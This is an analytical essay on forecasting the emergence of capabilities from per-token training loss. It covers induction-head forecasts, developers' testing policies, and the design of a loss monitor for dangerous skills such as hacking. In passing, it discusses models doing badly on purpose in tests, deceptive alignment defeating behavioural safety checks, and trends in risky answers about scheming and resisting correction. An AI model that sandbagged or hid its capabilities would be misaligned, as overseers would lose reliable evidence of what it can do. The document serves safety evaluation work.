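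Some patterns were harder to learn than others. With 32 bits instead of 16, the networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. In a second task, where each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, longer rows led to longer plateaus. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. So we can expect skills that need a few scattered pieces of information from a long text to arrive late, but we can't predict the training step at which they will arrive from this.

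These results seem to conflict with evidence that timing is stable. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models learned each task after similar amounts of training, and the attention heads needed for a task formed as the models learned it or just before. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens, and heads that copy names between 2 and 8 billion. In the five-seed study by Chang, Tu and Bergen, the learning times of single tokens also correlated at 0.84 between runs.

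Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. A correlation over a million tokens mostly reflects differences between tokens, some of which the model learns a hundred times later than others. Suppose that learning times typically differ between tokens by a factor of five. With a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale, a token's learning time in a typical run could still differ from its average by a factor of about two. If a token's loss usually drops at step 20,000, it could easily drop at step 10,000 or 40,000 in a particular run.

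The studies also used different numbers of prompts per task. Tigges and colleagues used 70 to 200, while Baherwani and colleagues used one. Within a single run, the model began to get different prompts of the same copying task right at different training steps, though it mostly seemed to use the same mechanism for all of them. The important attention heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Averaging over many prompts smooths out these differences in timing, but it can't remove a delay that affects the whole run.

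Model size also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks any faster, and on indirect object identification the two largest were slower than some medium-sized ones. Baherwani and colleagues found the largest differences between seeds in very small models, some of which could barely learn the task. Tigges and colleagues mostly had one run per size, so they couldn't have seen much variation between seeds. Barez and colleagues report a study of many Pythia seeds in which most runs developed similarly but a few were very different.

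Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they can easily mistake chance for a trend. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that choosing which seed to plot can make progress across model sizes look either smooth or sudden. If half of all runs at some size succeed, the best forecast before training is a 50% chance of success, and improving on it requires measurements from the run itself.

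### Forecasting induction heads run by run

Howe tried to forecast when a capability would arrive in individual training runs. The models were two-layer Transformers, small enough to train on one consumer graphics card, and they learned an artificial language in which each token's probability depended on the token before it. Some sequences appeared twice in the same text. Howe counted the capability as having arrived once a model's loss on the second copy of a random sequence was at least 2 nats lower than on the first at two evaluations in a row.

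Thirty runs with identical settings and different seeds reached this point between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Howe compared several possible predictors of it. The most successful was the formation of the previous-token head, which must exist before an induction head can work. Howe's rule detected this when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a threshold.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn to copy. Ten saw the same language without repeated sequences, and five had only one layer, which isn't enough for an induction head. The previous-token head did not form in the first ten, because in this language attention to the previous token is useful only for copying. Howe had predicted that it would form and cause false alarms. The rule gave no false alarms in 18 models that could not learn to copy, including three from a later test.

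Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. Each token depended on the two before it, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required a small early improvement in copying at the same evaluation.

| Signal | Language | Rank correlation with arrival | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
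|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean training loss below the best threshold | original | 0.977 | 50 | not given |
| Early improvement in copying | original | −0.03 | none usable | not given |
| Previous-token head | original | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 10 |
| Previous-token head | designed to mislead | not given | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and early copying together | designed to mislead | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
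| Early rise in the induction head's own score | designed to mislead | 0.988 | 550 | 0 of 10 |

Mean loss ranked the original runs exactly as well as the previous-token head did, but only 50 steps ahead, so it was detecting the change as it happened. In the original language, only the previous-token head gave a useful early warning. The result for early copying is the most discouraging for token losses, because copying performance is itself a difference between token losses, and its first small improvements did not help predict when the large one would come.

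Howe set the intervals using split-conformal calibration, which applies the forecast to one set of runs, records the errors, and makes the interval wide enough to have covered the required share of them. Howe forecast that copying would arrive 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150, and it did so in all 15 runs that had been set aside. Copying arrived within the same 1,750-step span in all 30 runs, so a forecast without monitoring could have given a window of that width. Monitoring the head narrowed the window to 300 steps.

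Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training new models. The predicted interval was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language of the same type. But halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and arrival 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed delay of 975 steps would have failed in those runs.

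A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to arrival, so

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 10,000 would mean arrival at about step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. Ranges calculated this way included the actual arrival step in all five runs of a new test with another learning rate. However, the more general rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, its range is about 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step window that needed no monitoring. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84% of the arrival step, or whether the fraction would be the same for another skill.

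The appropriate rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be almost 9%, which would mean up to 90 false alarms for a developer monitoring 1,000 absent skills. Howe also found that rules with few false alarms can be fragile. In separate experiments on grokking, a rule that combined several signals, including the overall size of the parameters, gave 10,400 steps of warning under ordinary training. The rule lost its advantage when Howe changed the training so that parameter size no longer tracked the time of grokking. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it mainly reflected which runs Howe had altered.

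Published checkpoints of larger models support the order of events but are too far apart to test the timing. In Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head was already forming at 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could hardly copy. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, they copied well. One OLMo-2 model had the head but not the copying ability at 1 billion tokens, and had both at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe used. The lead in that model could be almost anything up to 20 billion tokens.

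The evidence for forecasts of single runs covers only one skill, copying, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Copying was also a favourable case, because researchers already knew which attention head has to form first. For most skills, nobody knows what has to form first. Developers of the largest models have only one run of each, and no blocked runs to test for false alarms.

Token losses could still help detect precursors that improve prediction on their own. In the language designed to mislead, a previous-token head improves the prediction of tokens that depend on the two before them, so a drop in the loss on those tokens should reveal the head without looking inside the model. This drop would precede copying in ordinary runs, but it would also occur in runs where copying never arrives. A developer could therefore use it as a reason to test for copying more often, but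 not to predict that copying will arrive.

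## Use in forecasting dangerous capabilities

A drop in token loss can be useful even if developers use it only to decide when to test a model during training. The capabilities they worry about most include hacking, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Thorough tests for these can take skilled people days or weeks, so running them on every checkpoint isn't practical.

### When developers test

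The first company policies tied testing for dangerous capabilities to the amount of training. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from finetuning and tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year required testing after every twofold increase, and in its Frontier Safety Framework of 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the method quadruples it.

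These triggers can leave long gaps. A run that passes a fourfold trigger a quarter of the way through training doesn't reach the next one until training ends.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Under its 2025 version, OpenAI starts with automated tests and runs more thorough ones if the scores pass a preset level. Google DeepMind added alert thresholds, set low enough that a model should cross them before it becomes dangerous. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to light tests of their most capable models at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, computation or stage of development. They also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk.

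Loss already plays a small role in forecasting dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed loss on a test set as one way to measure effective compute. Pachocki's proposal would give loss a much larger role. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

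All of these uses concern the aggregate loss, which can trigger a test but doesn't indicate which test to run. The losses on groups of tokens might help in choosing a test, and might also prompt one between two scheduled tests.

### Designing a monitor

A developer who wants early warning that a model is learning to exploit software flaws first needs text that a model can predict well only if it understands such flaws. Public reports of newly discovered flaws are a good source, as long as they appeared after the developer collected the training data. For example, a report might show a program that sets aside space for 16 numbers of 4 bytes each and copies in a user's message without checking its length. The report explains that any message longer than 64 bytes overwrites other data. A model can't copy the "64" from earlier in the text, so its loss on that token depends partly on whether it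 understands the program. Testing the model on an altered version with space for 24 numbers, where the answer is 96, helps rule out memorization.

Predicting most words in such a report requires only a knowledge of ordinary English. To find the informative tokens, the developer could compare two fully trained models, one good at finding flaws and one bad at it, and keep the tokens on which the better model has a much lower loss. Someone would still have to read a sample of these tokens, because the better model may predict some of them well for unrelated reasons.

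The developer also needs control tokens from the same programs that have nothing to do with flaws, such as the number of times a loop runs. If the loss falls equally on both sets, the model has probably just become better at reading code. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide a way to make this comparison across models. They divide the error on one kind of text by the error on a baseline, and fit

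$$G(F) = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

where $F$ is the amount of training computation, $\gamma$ sets the initial ratio and $\Delta\beta$ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If $\Delta\beta$ is negative, the first kind of text is catching up. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats on the flaw tokens and 2.0 on the controls, a ratio of 1.5. If both fall by 40%, to 1.8 and 1.2, the ratio stays the same. If the loss on the flaw tokens falls to 1.2 as well, the ratio is 1, and the model has improved at something more specific than reading code.

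The format of multiple-choice questions affects both how well models score and how closely their loss follows training computation. Held and colleagues compared three formats on MMLU. When models chose between the letters A to D, they scored up to 82.0%, but computation explained only 28% of the variation in their loss. When models had to continue the question with the text of an answer, computation explained 68%, but the best score was 57.7%. When the options were listed and each letter was scored together with its full text, computation explained 61% and the best score was 81.3%. A monitor would do best with this last format, because the loss stays fairly predictable and models can still show most of their ability.

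Next, the developer divides the tokens into groups, one for each kind of flaw, with perhaps 100 tokens from 100 different programs in each. It could also find groups that nobody has named by clustering tokens according to their gradients in its previous model. With similar groups for other dangerous skills, and for the ordinary skills they build on, the monitor might track 1,000 groups.

If each of those 100,000 tokens needs 1,000 tokens of context, the model processes 100 million tokens at every check. Processing a token without training on it takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a check takes as much computation as training on about 33 million tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 150 checks would add about 0.03% to the computation. The developer can also discard each checkpoint after measuring its losses, which avoids the storage problem that limits POLCA and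 many data attribution methods.

The alarm rule compares each group's loss with what its recent past would suggest. Let $\bar G_g$ be the average ratio of group $g$'s loss to the control loss over the last few checks. The monitor raises an alarm at check $t$ if

$$\bar G_g\,\ell_{\text{control}}(t) - \ell_g(t) > c\,\sigma_g$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the typical error of this forecast when nothing special is happening, and $c$ sets how strict the rule is. If the recent ratio is 1.5 and the control loss is now 1.9, the forecast for the group is 2.85 nats. A measured loss of 2.45 is 0.40 nats too low. If $\sigma_g$ is 0.08 nats, that is five times the typical error and well worth investigating.

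An alarm should lead to a direct test of the capability. A model midway through pretraining doesn't follow instructions reliably, so the testers would put worked examples in the prompt or briefly finetune a copy. They would then let the model attack programs with known flaws on an isolated computer. An automated test could handle most alarms, with experts examining only cases where the model had some success.

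### How many alarms would be false?

If each group has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at a given check, 1,000 groups produce about ten false alarms per check. With checks every 1,000 steps of a run as long as Pythia's, that adds up to about 1,430 false alarms. If the loss on five groups dropped suddenly during the run, and the monitor caught all five, only about 1 alarm in 290 would be real.

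The developer can make the rule stricter or wait to see whether a drop lasts. In the table, forecast errors are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 nats and to be independent from one check to the next.

| Rule | False alarms per check | False alarms in 143 checks | Size of drop caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance per group | 10 | 1,430 | 0.19 nats |
| 1% chance, and the loss must still be as low at the next check | 0.1 | 14 | 0.23 nats |
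| 0.001% chance per group | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.34 nats |

In the table, waiting for a second check removes 99% of the false alarms and hardly reduces sensitivity. But it delays every alarm by one check, which matters if the capability arrives soon after the drop. In practice it would also remove fewer false alarms, because a loss that is unusually low at one check may well be low at the next. If 30% of the false drops persisted, there would still be three false alarms per check.

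Forecast errors are also correlated between groups. This doesn't change the average of ten false alarms per check, but the alarms might come in bursts, with none at most checks and 200 when the developer changes the learning rate or the mixture of data. The control tokens remove any effect of such a change that is the same for all code. To find out how often the remaining effects cause alarms, the developer could run the same rule on random groups of tokens with similar losses.

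Random groups can only measure false alarms caused by noise, but many real drops in loss will also be harmless. For instance, the loss on reports of flaws could fall because the model has learned how such reports usually begin. No statistical threshold removes these alarms, and only the direct test can show that the model still can't attack anything.

Missed capabilities are harder to count than false alarms, since nobody investigates when the monitor raises no alarm. The developer could run the direct test at some randomly chosen checks that raised no alarm. If 20 such tests found nothing, the share of these checks with a missed capability could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. So the lack of an alarm would be a poor reason to skip a scheduled test.

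### Measuring without the model's cooperation

In an ordinary hacking test, a model has to understand the task, use the tools and try to succeed. A model that has only just learned the relevant skill may fail because it doesn't understand what the testers want. A fully trained model may refuse, or do badly on purpose. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Measuring loss on a fixed text avoids much of this problem because the model only has to predict the next token, which is what pretraining trains it to do.

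Per-token loss has less of an advantage after pretraining. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so its loss on a human expert's report may rise even though it understands flaws better than before. A developer that wanted to hide progress could also raise the loss deliberately. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other model. Such manipulation is a serious problem if a regulator relies on the results, but hardly a concern for a company that uses the monitor to learn about its own model.

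### Dangerous skills made of ordinary ones

A developer might remove material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse. If this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, but the previous model scored only 30%, removing the material has undone only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

If a model could find software flaws even though reports of attacks had been filtered out of its training data, most of the skill probably came from general ability at programming and reasoning. The filter might also have missed some relevant text, or the model might have picked up part of the skill in later stages of training. A monitor that measures loss on reports of attacks could easily underestimate such a model. Having seen few of these reports, the model would probably have a high loss on their jargon and style, even if it could find flaws by reading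 the code.

A model can also gain a dangerous skill without a sharp drop in any group's loss. Suppose an attack has five parts, each relying on a different ordinary skill. If the chance of getting each part right rises from 70% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 17% to 59%, but the loss on each part falls by only 0.25 nats. Over ten checks, that is a drop of 0.025 nats per check, far too little to trigger any of the rules in the table.

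To catch this, the monitor would need a second rule based on levels. The developer would estimate the chance of success on each part, multiply the results, and run a direct test when the product passed, say, 10%. Gradual progress makes this easier because the developer has more time to notice the product approaching the threshold. But the developer has to know what the parts are, and an attacker may combine skills in a way the developer hadn't considered. The calculation also assumes that the model can combine the skills as soon as it has them.

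### Ability that comes after pretraining

Monitoring pretraining loss would have missed much of the recent progress in capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this acceleration to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

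Ivanov estimates that capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier of models with public weights. Among 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 at the frontier. If the most capable closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into improving their models in other ways. Lorica mentions the incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

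A developer can't use a model's pretraining losses to rule out dangerous capabilities. After an alarm, the direct test should use a copy with some of the later training and the tools that the finished model would have. The result is still only a lower limit on what the model can do, since the developer may find better methods before release. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy addressed this problem by requiring new tests every three months, even if the pretrained model hadn't changed.

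Forecasts of what models can do as agents, which act over many steps with tools, usually start from data other than per-token loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods whose inputs included computation, release date and overall results on other tests. Monitoring per-token loss could add to such forecasts but couldn't replace them.

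### Unforeseen skills and outside access

Monitoring a skill requires text that depends on it, and nobody can collect such text for a skill they haven't thought of. Gradient clustering can group tokens without anyone naming the skill first, but it works only on tokens that some existing model already predicts well. The best available substitute is probably to track a very broad range of ordinary skills and investigate any large drop in loss that nobody can explain. This would raise more alarms about harmless changes.

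Outsiders can't measure losses on checkpoints they don't have. Figures like those from OpenAI give one value per model, measured on the company's own code. Researchers can use them to compare finished models, but not to see how loss changed during a run or on which tokens. A regulator could send test texts to a developer and ask for the loss on each group at every check, but the developer could then train on the texts or on near-copies. An auditor working inside the company could keep the texts secret and run the measurements, but the company would have to give an outsider access to some of its most closely guarded models.

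### The nearest evidence

No one has published a test of a token-loss monitor on a dangerous capability in a frontier model. The closest work on scaling is by Held and colleagues, who trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets. They used 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour, which Anthropic researchers had written with the help of language models, and sorted them into five clusters. For each, they measured the average probability a model assigned to the risky answers.

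| Cluster | Trend with more computation |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | rises |
| Influence over people | rises |
| Self-replication | rises |
| Scheming | flat, or falls slightly |
| Incorrigibility (resisting correction) | flat, or falls |

The split appeared with all three datasets, although it was mild in the one without general web text. The falls were also small. The steepest was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation, or less than one point across the range of model sizes.

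This shows that groups of questions can follow different trends even when their average suggests a modest overall rise. It is weak evidence about danger, because the questions measure agreement with statements. A model can give more probability to an answer in favour of improving itself without becoming able to improve itself. A flat trend for scheming in pretrained models is also weak evidence of safety if later training can produce scheming. The models were also small, and the largest compute budget was about a two-hundredth of what the biggest Pythia model used.

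In the same experiments, Held and colleagues measured loss on regional varieties of English. With the amount of training data fixed, larger models improved more on some varieties than on others. When the researchers gave a 40-million-parameter model more data instead, its losses on all varieties fell in parallel. If dangerous skills behaved the same way, comparing model sizes would reveal relative changes that comparing checkpoints from one run would miss. But this might not carry over to hacking, because varieties of one language require mostly the same skills, and a 40-million-parameter model may be too small to learn the differences.

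A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests, but users will send it millions, so the test may miss a request that produces a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this problem by estimating, for each request, the probability that the model will give the dangerous answer. If the answer is a fixed text, that probability follows directly from its total loss, the sum of its token losses.

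The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests. The lowest total loss falls as a power of that number. Suppose the lowest total loss is 16 nats among 100 requests and 11.3 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by about 0.71, so among a million requests it should be about 4. The highest probability should then rise from roughly 1 in 80,000 among 1,000 requests to almost 2% among a million, although no test request came close to 2%. The researchers made such forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

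This is good evidence that token losses contain information about dangerous behaviour long before it appears in a sample. However, the forecast extrapolates from few requests to many for a fixed model. To forecast across training, a developer would have to repeat the measurement at successive checkpoints, and the trend would have to be equally regular, which it would not be if the model learned the behaviour suddenly.

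### What faster progress does to lead time

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to run the test and make a decision. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Suppose the loss on a group of tokens drops when a company's best aggregate loss is still 0.01 nats above the level at which the capability arrives. The company would have about five and a half months at the earlier rate of 0.022 nats a year, but only 23 days at the later rate of 0.156.

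That estimate depends on how one fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, which did the analysis, puts the acceleration at four to ten times. The 23 days would then be between 17 and 41. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss hadn't been as flat before.

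The acceleration may not last. On the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects that backlog, and the pace should slow once it is used up. Mowshowitz reports a more basic worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. For instance, OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train on more code. Ivanov's results make that explanation somewhat less likely, since losses on code, web text and other material showed much the same pattern in models with public weights.

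Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break when the loss began to fall faster. Epoch's index rises by 16.6 points a year at the frontier. If that pace held throughout, each one-nat fall in OpenAI's loss corresponded to a rise of about 750 points before 2026 and about 110 afterwards. The comparison is rough because the index covers all companies, not only OpenAI. A developer who had calibrated a loss-based alarm on the earlier models would have expected about seven times the actual capability gain from the newer ones.

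METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Better use of output tokens could raise the indices while the loss stays flat, as seems to have happened before 2026. If this is right, the recent fall in loss may have produced ability that the tests don't yet measure or that later training hasn't yet brought out. It would then be unwise to take the steady indices as a sign that there is as much time as before.

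Lead time within a run shrinks when a model learns faster. In Howe's experiments on copying, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the arrival of the capability. If the same were true of hacking, and a model learned it on day 60 of a run, the alarm would leave just under ten days. A better training method that got the model there by day 30 would leave about five. More frequent checks would save a little time and cost almost nothing, but the direct test takes much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a thorough test takes three weeks, a developer with five days of warning has to pause the run or let the model reach the capability before anyone knows the result. The developer would need to make that choice before the alarm,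 because five days is also very little time to agree on a pause.
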